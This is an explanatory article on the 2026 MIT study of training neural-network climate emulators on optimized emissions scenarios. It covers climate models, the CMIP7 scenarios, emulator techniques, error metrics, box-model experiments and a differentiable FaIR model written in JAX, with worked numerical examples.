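# Training climate emulators on optimized emissions scenarios: the MIT method of 2026

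## Climate emulators and the result MIT reported in November 2026

A climate emulator is a statistical or machine-learning model that imitates a physics-based climate model. Researchers run the physics-based model a few times, train the emulator on the output, and then use it to estimate in seconds how the climate would respond to emissions scenarios they haven't simulated. People who plan power grids, farming or public health want such estimates for far more scenarios than physics-based models can cover.

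In November 2026 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a climate emulator trained on one optimized emissions path predicted the warming from other paths more accurately than an emulator of the same type trained on six standard paths. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) computed this artificial path with an optimization algorithm, ran it through a climate model, and trained a small neural network on the resulting temperatures. The climate model was a simple one, a few equations that turn emissions into global mean temperature. In a second test, with carbon dioxide as the only pollutant, they ran their artificial paths through the MIT Earth System Model (MESM), a mid-sized model that resolves latitude but not longitude in the atmosphere. They again found gains on scenarios outside the standard six.

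The study by Womack and colleagues appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), volume 123, issue 46, as article e2620731123. *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction* (Zewe, 2026) announced it in MIT News on 12 November. Christopher Womack, the lead author, earned his doctorate at MIT in 2026 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich. Five of his six co-authors work at MIT: Shahine Bouabid and Glenn Flierl in the Department of Earth, Atmospheric and Planetary Sciences, Andrei Sokolov and Popat Salunke in the Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy, and Noelle Selin, the senior author, who directs that center. The sixth, Sebastian Eastham, is at Imperial College London.

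The announcement went further than the experiments. Zewe explains that emulator developers often train on six to eight scenarios and must run each one through a full-scale climate model. The longer text of the release, which WebWire (2026) distributed under the same title, says that a user of the new method "would only need to run that model once". Womack and colleagues have not yet run an optimized scenario through a full-scale model and leave that to future work, so the single run is still an expectation based on two models that need less computing power.

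### Climate models and their cost

An Earth system model (ESM) is a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice that needs a supercomputer. A modeller supplies emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles suspended in the air), and the model solves a large set of coupled equations step by step through time to calculate temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind across the globe. Because the climate is chaotic, a tiny change in the starting state leads to different weather later, so a single simulation mixes the response to emissions with chance fluctuations. Modellers therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same scenario from slightly different starting states, and average the results.

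A high-resolution Earth system model may simulate only 10 to 20 years per day on several thousand processor cores, according to *On the theory and optimal design of emulators for climate impact assessment* (Womack, 2026), the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study. At that speed, a 250-year run takes roughly 12 to 25 days. An ensemble of five such runs takes two to four months if the machine handles them one after another. Running them at the same time shortens the wait to weeks but requires five times as many processors. Womack estimates that the whole exercise takes several months or more, including set-up, output processing and restarts.

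Modellers can also use simpler physical models that need less computation. A simple climate model (SCM) consists of a few equations that turn emissions into global mean temperature. The one in the MIT study derives from FaIR (Finite amplitude Impulse Response), a widely used SCM that tracks how carbon dioxide leaves the air and how the ocean delays warming. It is fast, but a single global figure is little help to someone planning for one region. Models of intermediate complexity, such as MESM, represent more of the climate system with much less computation than an ESM, generally by giving up spatial detail.

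Unlike all of these, an emulator gets its numbers from a flexible function fitted to the output of another model. Its builders rely on that model's equations for carbon uptake and ocean heat instead of writing their own. If the output contains regional maps, the function can reproduce them with almost no computation per scenario. The drawback is that it may violate the physics on an emissions path unlike those in its training data.

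Womack and colleagues emulate a simple climate model as a stand-in for an ESM because their method takes thousands of simulations, too many to run on an ESM. The simple model already runs quickly, so there is little practical need for an emulator of it.

### Emissions scenarios and the project that supplies them

An emissions scenario is a year-by-year path of emissions that modellers use as input to a climate model. It usually covers several forcing agents, or substances whose emissions warm or cool the climate. The MIT study includes five. Carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and nitrous oxide are greenhouse gases, which warm the planet by trapping heat. Sulfur emissions cool the planet by forming particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Black carbon, or soot, warms the planet by absorbing sunlight. Part of any CO2 emission stays in the air for centuries, while the temperature responds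 to a change in sulfur emissions almost at once.

Modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios so that they can compare their results. The World Climate Research Programme organizes this work through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase, CMIP7. One branch, ScenarioMIP, designs the policy scenarios, which are paths of emissions and land use based on assumptions about energy, technology and climate policy. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues set out the current scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They expect warming in 2100 to range across these scenarios from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C above the 1850–1900 level.

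There are only seven of these scenarios because running them takes so much computing time. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask centres to run each one from 2025 to 2150, ideally at least five times. At the speed Womack describes, a high-resolution ESM would take seven to fourteen months to simulate those roughly 4,375 years, not counting the longer extensions to the year 2500.

The range of emissions has also narrowed since the previous phase. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, the highest emissions path is lower than before, and preliminary estimates indicate that the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. In earlier phases, ScenarioMIP prescribed atmospheric CO2 concentrations, but most CMIP7 runs are to start from CO2 emissions, from which the ESM calculates the concentration. An emulator that predicts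 temperature directly from emissions needs training data from runs like these.

Womack and colleagues compare their method with a baseline emulator, a neural network trained on ScenarioMIP's first-priority scenarios, which they call Priority 1 and which are Tier 1 in the final protocol. Because they worked from a preprint of the protocol, they have six scenarios, some under older names. The final list adds a seventh, High-to-Low, in which emissions stay high until the second half of the century and then drop to net zero CO2 by 2100. In the table, overshoot means that temperature passes a level and later falls back, and net negative emissions mean that people remove more from the air than they put in.

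| Scenario in the MIT study | Emissions path | Counterpart in the final protocol |
|---|---|---|
| H-ext (High, extended to 2500) | High emissions, for exploring the most severe impacts | High |
| M (Medium) | In line with current policies | Medium |
| ML (Medium-Low) | Delayed cuts, too small to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement | Medium-to-Low |
| L (Low) | Likely to keep warming below 2 °C | Low |
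| VLLO-ext (Very Low with Limited Overshoot, extended to 2500) | Limits warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 with a small overshoot | Very Low |
| VLHO (Very Low after High Overshoot) | Similar temperature in 2100, after later cuts, a larger overshoot and net-negative emissions | Low-to-Negative |

ScenarioMIP's designers wanted plausible futures to serve climate science, research on impacts, and policy, not to train neural networks. Emulator developers use the output mainly because it exists and they cannot afford to commission their own simulations. Womack and colleagues argue that the standard scenarios are too similar in structure to provide all the training an emulator needs.

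### Kinds of emulator

The oldest technique, pattern scaling, dates from around 1990. It fits a straight line between local temperature and global mean temperature for each place. If a spot in the Arctic warms by 2.5 °C for every degree of global warming, then 2 °C of global warming means 5 °C there. This works well while the forcing grows steadily and keeps the same geographical pattern. It fails on overshoot paths, because local temperatures at a given global temperature can differ depending on whether the globe is warming or cooling.

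Response functions deal with that by treating the present temperature as the sum of the remaining effects of every past push on the climate. A fitted curve gives the effect that remains after one year, ten years or a hundred. Womack, Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation*, compared several techniques on idealized models and found response functions the most accurate across the scenarios they tried, with a particular advantage over pattern scaling. However, response functions assume that effects add up, and neither they nor pattern scaling can generate the random year-to-year variation of a real climate.

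Neural networks that map emissions to climate do not assume additivity. Some are large generative models that produce whole maps of temperature and humidity with realistic variation. The network in the MIT study is among the simpler ones. It takes in a summary of emissions up to a given year and returns that year's temperature, as one global figure when it imitates the simple model and as one figure per latitude band when it imitates MESM. It does not predict rainfall or extremes. The researchers chose the simplest architecture so that any difference in accuracy would come mainly from the training data.

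Much recent work has gone into another kind of emulator, which simulates the atmosphere or ocean step by step, as a weather model does. Examples are ACE for the atmosphere and Samudra for the ocean. Four days before MIT's announcement, Gavin (2026) described a benchmark of the atmospheric emulators in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. The emulators did well at the forecasts they were designed for, but gave widely differing and mostly unreliable answers when testers raised ocean temperatures uniformly. They also have no built-in response to CO2, so they cannot yet project warming from an emissions path. Gavin also mentioned work presented at a recent workshop, which suggested that training on nearly random, unphysical ocean temperatures might help these emulators separate cause from correlation. Womack and colleagues arrived at a related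 idea for a much smaller network, using an algorithm to choose the unrealistic inputs.

### How a small neural network learns

The simplest neural network, called a multi-layer perceptron, is a formula with many adjustable numbers. With inputs x that describe past emissions, the temperature T comes out as

T = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · tanh(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

Each term j is one "neuron". It multiplies every input by a weight w, adds the products and an offset b, and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. The network then adds up the neurons' results, each multiplied by its own weight v, and adds a constant c. Without the S-shaped curve, the network could fit only straight-line relations. The version Womack describes for the simple climate model has sixteen neurons and five inputs per forcing agent. For CO2 alone, that makes 113 adjustable numbers. This is a tiny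 network by current standards, and an ordinary laptop could train it.

Training means finding good values for those numbers, usually by gradient descent. The software measures the network's error on the training data, calculates how the error would change if each number moved slightly, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

Suppose an emulator has a single weight, w, and predicts warming in °C as w times cumulative emissions in thousands of gigatonnes of CO2. For an input of 2, the climate model gives 0.9 °C. With w at 0.3, the emulator predicts 0.6 °C, and the squared error is 0.09. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) × 2 = −1.2, so raising w reduces the error. Increasing it by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings w to 0.36 and the prediction to 0.72 °C, and the squared error drops to about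 0.03.

Womack and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which involves randomness, so two training runs produce slightly different networks. For the simple climate model, they repeat each experiment 50 times and report the median and the range containing the middle half of the results.

### Scoring an emulator

The study's main score is the normalized root mean squared error (NRMSE). For one scenario, this is the square root of the emulator's mean squared yearly error, divided by the largest absolute temperature change in that scenario. A lower score is better. Suppose the climate model gives warming of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.0 °C in four successive periods, and the emulator predicts 1.1, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.2 °C. The errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 °C. The mean of their squares is 0.025, and its square root is 0.158 °C. Dividing by the peak of 2.5 °C gives an NRMSE of 0.063.

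The same errors on a path that peaked at 5 °C would score 0.032. Without the division, hot scenarios would dominate any average, because errors in degrees tend to grow with warming. Most of the reported results are changes in NRMSE relative to the baseline emulator. A 40% improvement on a baseline score of 0.063, for example, would mean a new score of about 0.038.

For some tests they give R-squared instead, which compares the emulator's squared errors with those of a baseline that predicts the scenario's average temperature in every period. A perfect emulator scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example, the squared errors add up to 0.10 for the emulator and 1.19 for the baseline, so R-squared is 1 − 0.10/1.19, or about 0.92.

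The two scores can support different judgments of an emulator when temperature hardly changes. If the climate model had given 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 °C and the emulator had made the same errors, NRMSE would still be a fairly good 0.075, but R-squared would fall to −4, because guessing the average works very well when the path is nearly flat. A strongly negative R-squared may therefore reflect a large error, or only a modest one on a path with little variation.

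## Checking what the standard scenarios leave out

An emulator can reproduce every scenario in its training data and still go wrong on a new one. This happens when two different climates would warm by the same amount throughout the training scenarios. The emulator can't distinguish them from the data and may learn the wrong one. For simple systems, a modeller can calculate how severe this weakness is in a scenario before using computing time on a better one.

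### Fast and slow parts of the response

The climate responds to emissions on several timescales. The air and the land surface adjust within a few years, while the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. A common simplification treats global warming as a sum of components that follow the forcing at different speeds. Forcing here means the change in the Earth's heat balance that emissions cause, in watts per square metre. For component i,

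dTᵢ/dt = (aᵢF − Tᵢ) / τᵢ

F is the forcing, Tᵢ is the component's share of the warming, aᵢ is the warming it would eventually reach per unit of constant forcing, and τᵢ is its response time. Under constant forcing, a component covers about 63% of the distance to its final value in one response time.

If the forcing grows at a steady rate g, every component ends up growing at that same rate, and the equation gives

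Tᵢ = aᵢF / (1 + gτᵢ)

Suppose a hypothetical climate has two components, with response times of 4 and 200 years, and each contributes 0.5 °C per unit of forcing in the long run. If the forcing grows by 2% a year, the fast component gives 0.5/1.08 = 0.463 °C per unit and the slow one 0.5/5 = 0.1 °C, for a total of 0.563 °C. A second climate has only a fast component, with a response time of 4 years and a long-run warming of 0.608 °C per unit. It warms by 0.608/1.08, which is also 0.563 °C. As long as the growth continues, the two climates have the same temperature every year.

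They separate when the forcing is constant. The table shows the warming in °C after one unit of forcing switches on and stays on.

| Years since the forcing began | Two components | One fast component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Final value | 1.00 | 0.61 |

An emulator trained on the second climate under steadily growing forcing would run slightly too warm at first, happen to be right around year 50, and end up almost 40% too low.

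The match under growth is exact only if the forcing has always grown at 2%. If the forcing switches on in year 0 and grows from there, the slow component takes time to settle to that growth rate, so the data from the two climates differ slightly. On a path that reaches 4 °C after a century, the difference never exceeds 0.09 °C. Womack and colleagues put the random year-to-year variation at 0.117 °C, the average standard deviation in control runs of three climate models. A long record would average out some of that noise, but a fitting routine could also absorb much of the difference by adjusting the fast component a little.

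The same reasoning applies across regions. Suppose one region has only a fast component and another only a slow one, each with a long-run warming of 1 °C per unit of forcing. While forcing grows by 2% a year, they warm by 0.93 and 0.20 °C per unit, and the ratio between them stays constant. Once the forcing levels off, the slow region catches up and the pattern of warming changes. *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (Giani, Fiore and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory based on local energy balance to explain why climate models show a nearly fixed pattern in typical projections to 2100, while other research requires patterns that change over time. The pattern stays fixed if the forcing grows exponentially with an unchanging geography and the climate's feedbacks and dynamics are linear and constant. Many standard projections nearly meet these conditions, which explains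 much of the success of pattern scaling.

That regularity is a drawback for training. In the PNAS study, Womack and colleagues use this theory to argue that a high-warming path such as SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario of the previous CMIP phase, can reduce the temperature response to a single timescale, so an emulator trained on it cannot learn the other timescales.

The argument is weaker for a set of scenarios than for a single one. In the example, forcing that grew by 1% a year would give 0.647 °C per unit in the first climate and 0.585 °C in the second, so adding a second growth rate is enough to tell them apart. The six Priority 1 scenarios include paths that level off and paths that fall, so they must contain some information about the slow components, but its usefulness depends on how much of it can be detected above the noise.

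### The condition number

For a linear system there is a number that measures this. Womack sets it out in an appendix to his thesis, starting from the rule

T(n+1) = N T(n) + u(n)

T(n) is the list of temperatures in year n, with one entry for each component or region. N is a matrix that determines how one year's temperatures carry over into the next, and u(n) is the known forcing. In the two-component climate, N would have 0.78 and 0.995 on its diagonal, because the fast component keeps 78% of its warmth from one year to the next and the slow one keeps 99.5%. An emulator of this system is an estimate of N.

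To get that estimate, the modeller places the temperatures of successive years side by side as the columns of a data matrix, subtracts the forcing from the following year's temperatures, and looks for the matrix that best turns the first set into the second. The least-squares answer is

Ñ = [T(n+1) − u(n)] T(n)†

where Ñ is the estimate and the dagger marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest equivalent of division for a matrix that need not be square. Real records also contain noise ε, such as chance weather, which limits the accuracy of the estimate:

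‖Ñ − N‖ / ‖N‖ ≲ κ(T) · ‖ε‖ / ‖T‖

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and ≲ means "is at most roughly". The left side is the relative error in the estimated dynamics, and the last fraction is the noise relative to the signal. The factor κ is the condition number of the data matrix, the ratio of the variation in its strongest direction to the variation in its weakest. It equals 1 when the data vary equally in every direction and becomes very large when all the columns are nearly multiples of one another.

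With two snapshots of the two-component climate, taken 10 and 100 years after the forcing begins, κ is about 6 if the forcing is a constant step and about 47 if it grows by 2% a year. Noise at 1% of the signal could then cause an error in N of about 6% with the step and 47% with the growing forcing. If the forcing had always grown at 2% a year, every column would be a multiple of the same pair of numbers, so κ would be infinite no matter how many more years of the same path were added.

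Since the forcing determines the temperatures, a modeller could search for the forcing that makes κ as small as possible. Statisticians call this kind of problem optimal experimental design. In a related practice called system identification, engineers feed a system varied inputs and infer its dynamics from the output. Womack and colleagues cite 2017 work on system identification by Kravitz and colleagues to support the view that rapidly varying emissions reveal a lot about how a climate model responds.

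Womack uses the linear case only as motivation, because the bound doesn't carry over to the full problem. Realistic climate models are nonlinear, so there is no single N to recover. For example, the land and ocean take up CO2 less efficiently as carbon accumulates and the planet warms. A neural network's weights also have no true values to check them against, and its users care about how accurately it predicts a range of scenarios. The full method therefore replaces κ with the trained emulator's prediction error. The linear case still explains why an artificial path with abrupt changes might be more useful for training than a plausible one.

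### Experiments on miniature climates

Womack and colleagues examined the role of training data in a comparison of emulation techniques published in *Earth System Dynamics* in January 2026. They used miniature climate models that a computer can solve almost instantly, so they could compare each emulator's output with a known answer.

The first miniature climate has three boxes that stand for the air over land, over low-latitude ocean and over high-latitude ocean. Each box stores heat, loses some of it as it warms, and exchanges some with its neighbours. The researchers gave the boxes the heat capacities of 5, 150 and 1,500 metres of water. Without the exchange between boxes, their response times would be roughly 1, 10 and 300 years. The second has an atmosphere above an ocean, but the emulators are given only the atmosphere's temperature, so the ocean is a hidden variable. The third is the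 three-box model with random noise. The last is a modified version of the Lorenz equations, a simplified, chaotic model of convection from 1963. In this version, the average state is not quite proportional to the forcing.

The researchers ran each system under four forcing scenarios over 250 years. In the box models, *Abrupt* is a sudden jump equivalent to doubling CO2. *High Emissions* grows by about 2% a year, as in the example above, to 8.5 watts per square metre. *Plateau* rises and then levels off near 4.5, and *Overshoot* climbs to 4 in year 200 before dropping quickly. The researchers trained each data-driven emulator on one scenario and tested it on the other three.

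They compared six techniques. One is pattern scaling. Three others estimate a response function R, which weights each past push by the effect that remains:

T(t) = ∫ R(s) F(t − s) ds

Here s is the time since each push. For the two-component climate, R(s) is 0.125·exp(−s/4) + 0.0025·exp(−s/200). The most direct way to find R is to run two ensembles, one with a small added disturbance, and divide the difference between them by the size of the disturbance. This method is based on the fluctuation dissipation theorem. Deconvolution works backwards from the forcing and temperature of an ordinary run. Modal fitting assumes R is a sum of a few decaying exponentials and finds their sizes and response times. The last two techniques are dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which estimates a matrix like N, and an extended version that adds nonlinear terms.

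The table gives the median error in per cent over all combinations of training and test paths. This study divides the root mean squared error by the mean of the quantity instead of its maximum, so the figures cannot be compared with the NRMSE values in the PNAS study.

| Technique | Three boxes | Two boxes, ocean hidden | Three boxes with noise | Modified Lorenz system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | 23.3 | 20.2 | 23.3 | 11.9 |
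| Response function, paired ensembles | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 11.5 |
| Response function, deconvolution | 3.0 | 1.84 | 4.52 | 7.2 |
| Response function, modal fitting | 2.45 | 6.42 | 2.61 | 32.4 |
| DMD | 1.36 | 7.54 | 22.6 | 18.1 |
| Extended DMD | 1.36 | 7.54 | 22.6 | 17.5 |

Pattern scaling did worst in all three box experiments because it has no memory of past forcing. Response functions did best overall, but DMD beat two of the three response-function methods on the noise-free boxes, where its assumptions hold exactly, and modal fitting came last on the Lorenz system. Paired ensembles were the most reliable, but they need special simulations. On the Lorenz system, even the response function from 5,000 runs differed by 166% from the one the researchers obtained with 50,000, and no modelling centre could run an ESM that many times.

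These medians don't show how much the results depend on the training path. The next table breaks down the results of modal fitting on the noise-free three-box model, again in per cent.

| Training path | Error on Abrupt | Error on High Emissions | Error on Plateau | Error on Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | – | 1.3 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| High Emissions | 26 | – | 13 | 18 |
| Plateau | 5.2 | 2.9 | – | 2.0 |
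| Overshoot | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |

The same emulator of the same climate is more than ten times as accurate on Plateau and Overshoot when trained on a step as when trained on exponential growth. Womack and colleagues explain, as the two-component example suggests, that under exponential forcing the temperature is also an exponential, so the run shows only the timescale of the forcing. The fitting routine then has trouble finding the other timescales, even when it starts near the right values. Deconvolution had a similar weakness, with errors of 10 to 16% after training on High Emissions and 1.6 to 3.6% after training on Abrupt. When the ocean was hidden, modal fitting could identify both response times only from Abrupt.

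Plateau and Overshoot, which are closer to what climate policy might produce, caused a less obvious problem. Deconvolution trained on either one predicted the other with an error of about 0.7%, but its error on Abrupt was 8 to 9%. It had fitted the smooth paths without finding the true response, and a modeller who tested only on similar paths would not have noticed.

This comes from how deconvolution works. Any forcing path is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, and deconvolution finds the response at each frequency by dividing the temperature signal by the forcing signal. A smooth path contains almost no fast oscillation, so at high frequencies the calculation divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies any noise. In the noisy experiment, the researchers had to add a penalty on large values to keep the error from exceeding ten billion. The penalty stabilizes the answer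 but can't supply information that the forcing never produced.

### What a sudden step can teach

A step works so well in the box models because it sets off every component at once and then stays constant. The fast components settle first, while the slow ones remain visible for centuries. For a linear system, the temperature after a unit step is the running total of the response function R, so each year's increase gives R almost directly. Modelling centres already run a step experiment, an abrupt quadrupling of CO2, as part of the standard set of idealized tests called the DECK.

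Training on a step does not suit every emulator. Pattern scaling had errors of 31 to 50% when trained on the Abrupt path, compared with 13 to 30% when trained on the other three paths. It cannot represent the memory effects that a step reveals. The network in the PNAS study can use this information because its inputs summarize past emissions. But a single step in CO2 covers only one size of change, so in a nonlinear climate it doesn't show how the response differs at other levels. It also contains no information about methane or sulfur.

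The box experiments are also limited evidence about the standard scenarios, because each emulator learned from one idealized curve, whereas the baseline emulator in the PNAS study learns from six varied scenarios together. Womack and colleagues did not test such a combination in the box models. In *Taking climate emulators to the next level*, a short article for MIT, Womack is suitably cautious, writing that the standard pathways of the previous phase are "not necessarily the best choice to train on".

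### How much this matters for real projections

The errors of 20% and more found in a box model may be smaller in practice. Womack and colleagues point out that pattern scaling does better on most ScenarioMIP scenarios, because the forcing in those scenarios is closer to the exponential growth that pattern scaling requires. The Overshoot curve in the box models also falls faster than the standard scenario that inspired it.

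The most direct evidence comes from some of the same researchers and is fairly reassuring. In *Evidence that end-of-century emulation errors under overshoot remain largely within internal variability*, Bouabid, Womack and colleagues (2026) tested an emulator that predicts local climate from global mean temperature alone. Like pattern scaling, it has no memory of past forcing, so overshoot should be a hard test for it. The team compared its end-of-century mean temperature, maximum daily temperature and precipitation with those from ten simulations by one ESM under an aggressive overshoot scenario.

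The emulator had biases, but for 99% of land regions the climate's chance fluctuations largely outweighed them. Where the biases approached or exceeded those fluctuations, the main cause was a rapid local fall in aerosol emissions. Adding a measure of aerosols in the air as a second input helped reduce the errors.

The missing memory may therefore be a minor problem for someone who wants regional temperatures around 2100, at least if other ESMs behave like this one. The aerosol result points to a different gap in the training data. When greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions rise and fall together, their effects are hard to separate. The missing memory could still matter, because a bias smaller than the chance fluctuations shifts the long-term average, and a comparison at the end of the century leaves out the later period, when the slowest components matter most. In the two-component example,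 the two climates were indistinguishable 50 years after a step but differed by a quarter after 200 years.

An emulator that takes global mean temperature as its input relies on another model to calculate that temperature from emissions. The network that imitates the simple climate model in the PNAS study has to learn that step itself. Bouabid and colleagues did not test that step, where better training scenarios could help most.

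## Building the simple climate model and the emulator

The method needs a simple climate model and a small neural network that learns to imitate it before any optimization can begin. Womack and colleagues wrote both programs so that software could trace how each year's emissions affect the final result.

They took the climate model's equations from FaIR, in the version Leach, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) published in *FaIRv2.0.0*. FaIR has six core equations and is simple enough that its developers also supply it as an Excel spreadsheet. Most models of this kind can simulate tens of thousands of years per minute on an ordinary computer.

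### From emissions to concentrations

FaIR divides the extra CO2 in the air among four reservoirs. They don't correspond to physical stores such as the soil or the deep ocean. Each one represents a different speed at which CO2 leaves the air. For reservoir i,

dRᵢ/dt = aᵢE − Rᵢ / (ατᵢ)

Rᵢ is the amount of CO2 in the reservoir, E is the emissions per year, aᵢ is the fraction of emissions that enters this reservoir, and τᵢ is its decay time in years. The factor α lengthens or shortens all the decay times together. The concentration is then

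C = C₀ + ΣRᵢ

where C₀ is the pre-industrial level, 278 parts per million (ppm), and the sum includes a conversion from tonnes to ppm.

With the default settings, roughly a quarter of each emission enters each reservoir. Three of the decay times are about 4, 40 and 400 years, and the fourth is so long that the reservoir hardly empties. About 47% of a sudden emission is still in the air a century later if α stays at 1, and 54% if α is 2.

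FaIR recalculates α at every step:

α = g₀ · exp[(r₀ + rᵤGᵤ + rₜT + rₐGₐ) / g₁]

Gᵤ is the total amount of the gas that has left the air since the start of the run, T is the warming so far, and Gₐ is the extra amount still in the air. The constants rᵤ, rₜ and rₐ give the strength of these three feedbacks, and r₀ is the starting value. Together, the terms in round brackets estimate the average percentage of a sudden emission that remains in the air over the following 100 years. The other two constants come from the reservoirs themselves:

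g₁ = Σ aᵢτᵢ[1 − (1 + 100/τᵢ)e^(−100/τᵢ)]

g₀ = exp(−Σ aᵢτᵢ[1 − e^(−100/τᵢ)] / g₁)

With the rounded figures above, α is 1 when the average is about 57% and 2 when it is about 65%. A rise in α represents weakening CO2 uptake, which is one reason realistic climate models are nonlinear.

The model uses the same equations for the other two greenhouse gases, methane and nitrous oxide, but with a single reservoir each. Methane's decay time depends on the temperature and on how much methane is already in the air, while nitrous oxide's is constant.

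### From concentrations to temperature

Each greenhouse gas contributes a forcing of

F = f₁ ln(C/C₀) + f₂(C − C₀) + f₃(√C − √C₀)

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are constants for that gas. FaIR uses the logarithm and the square root for CO2, and only the square root for methane and nitrous oxide. All three gases therefore have less effect per additional tonne as they build up.

Sulfur and black carbon particles stay in the air so briefly that FaIR skips the concentration and calculates their forcing directly from that year's emissions. Without organic carbon, which is not among the MIT model's five agents, its aerosol terms reduce to

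F = s₁E_S + s₂ ln(1 + E_S/S₀) + bE_B

E_S and E_B are the emissions of sulfur and black carbon. The first term is the sunlight that sulfur particles reflect. The second is their effect on clouds, and this effect per tonne weakens as emissions grow. S₀ determines how quickly the cloud effect weakens, s₁ and s₂ set the strength of the two sulfur effects, and b combines the direct and cloud effects of black carbon.

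The model adds up all the forcings and passes the total F to three temperature components:

dSⱼ/dt = (qⱼF − Sⱼ) / dⱼ

T = S₁ + S₂ + S₃

This is the earlier equation for fast and slow components in FaIR's notation, where Sⱼ is a component's warming, qⱼ is its long-run warming per unit of forcing, and dⱼ is its response time. The default response times of Leach and colleagues are about 0.9, 8 and 355 years, and the corresponding values of qⱼ are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.39 °C per watt per square metre. Under a constant forcing of 1 watt per square metre, the temperature rises by 0.40 °C in 10 years, 0.57 °C in 100 years and 0.86 °C eventually, so a third of the warming happens after the first century.

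Womack and colleagues left out volcanoes, changes in the sun, and minor industrial gases such as CFCs and HFCs so they could focus on the main drivers of future warming and optimize fewer emissions paths. The model also has no random weather, so its data are noise-free and easier for an emulator to learn from than an ESM's.

### Why the model has to be differentiable

A 500-year path with five agents consists of 2,500 yearly emissions values. Improving it requires knowing how a small change in each value would affect the error of an emulator trained on the path. Testing the values one at a time would mean running 2,500 extra simulations and training a new emulator after each, all for a single update by the optimizer.

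Automatic differentiation gets the same information from the chain rule of calculus. Suppose one gigatonne of CO2 raises the concentration by 0.128 ppm, the forcing is 5 ln(C/278), and the fastest temperature component warms by 0.18 °C per unit of forcing. At 400 ppm, the slope of the forcing is 5/400, or 0.0125 per ppm. Multiplying the three slopes gives 0.128 × 0.0125 × 0.18, or about 0.0003 °C per gigatonne. At 800 ppm, the result would be half as large.

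JAX, the Python library in which the team wrote the climate model, does this for long programs. According to *JAX-SCM v1.0* (2026), which describes a model of a single column of air, JAX records the elementary operations during a run, already has an exact derivative for each one, and can then work backwards from the result to all the inputs at once. Davenport, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *JCM v1.1*, estimate that a backward pass through a large geophysical model often takes about three to six times as much computation as the simulation itself. If the result is a single number, such as an average error, one backward pass is enough for any number of inputs.

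Writing a model in JAX does not guarantee usable derivatives. The single-column model is not yet fully differentiable, because its developers still have to remove operations that block the calculation of derivatives. For example, a rule that switches abruptly at a threshold can have a slope of zero on both sides, which gives the optimizer no direction. FaIR's equations are mostly smooth curves, so they are well suited to differentiation. However, if emissions can be negative, the modeller must make sure that no logarithm or square root receives a negative number.

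### Calibrating the model to FaIR

In *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024) describe the standard way to find values for the constants in the equations. They derive plausible ranges from complex climate models and expert assessments, draw many random combinations, and keep those that agree with evidence such as past warming and the heat stored in the ocean. For version 1.4 they started with 1.6 million combinations, according to *FaIR calibration data*. The remaining combinations form an ensemble of possible climates that shows how uncertain the projections are.

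Womack and colleagues needed only one climate, so they took the median temperature response of this ensemble as their target and adjusted the constants of the JAX model by gradient descent until it gave similar temperatures. They measured the mismatch with the NRMSE.

They calibrated one agent at a time, using experiments in which only that agent changes, such as an abrupt quadrupling or a 1% annual increase. For each agent, they fitted the components separately, holding all other constants fixed, because errors in different components can cancel. For example, a model that keeps too much CO2 in the air but warms too little per unit of forcing could match the temperatures in one experiment but fail to match them in another.

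Womack and colleagues point out that this procedure doesn't require the expert intervention that standard techniques do. But it produces a single set of constants with no range of uncertainty, and the target depends on earlier choices. Smith and colleagues got two very different projections from the same future scenario when they calibrated FaIR with two different records of past emissions.

An imperfect match with FaIR matters little for the comparison between emulators, because both the baseline and the optimized emulator imitate the JAX model and the team scores them against its temperatures. The match matters more when someone uses the resulting emissions path in another climate model, so the team recalibrated the constants before using MESM.

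### What the emulator receives

The emulator has to predict the temperature from emissions alone, without access to the reservoirs or temperature components. Because the temperature depends on the whole history of emissions, the team condenses that history into five numbers per agent:

- emissions in the previous year
- cumulative emissions to date
- three moving averages of emissions, with timescales of 5, 30 and 100 years

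The averages are exponential, so the weight of each past year shrinks steadily with its age. In one common version, the average m for a timescale of N years follows the rule

m(t) = m(t−1) + β[E(t) − m(t−1)], with β = 1 − e^(−1/N)

For the three timescales, β is about 0.181, 0.033 and 0.010. Suppose that emissions are 10, 20 and 30 gigatonnes of CO2 in the first three years and zero from then on. If every average starts at zero, the network receives these inputs, in gigatonnes for the cumulative total and gigatonnes per year for the rest:

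| Year to predict | Previous year | Cumulative | 5-year average | 30-year average | 100-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 5.11 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 9.62 | 1.92 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 7.88 | 1.86 | 0.59 |
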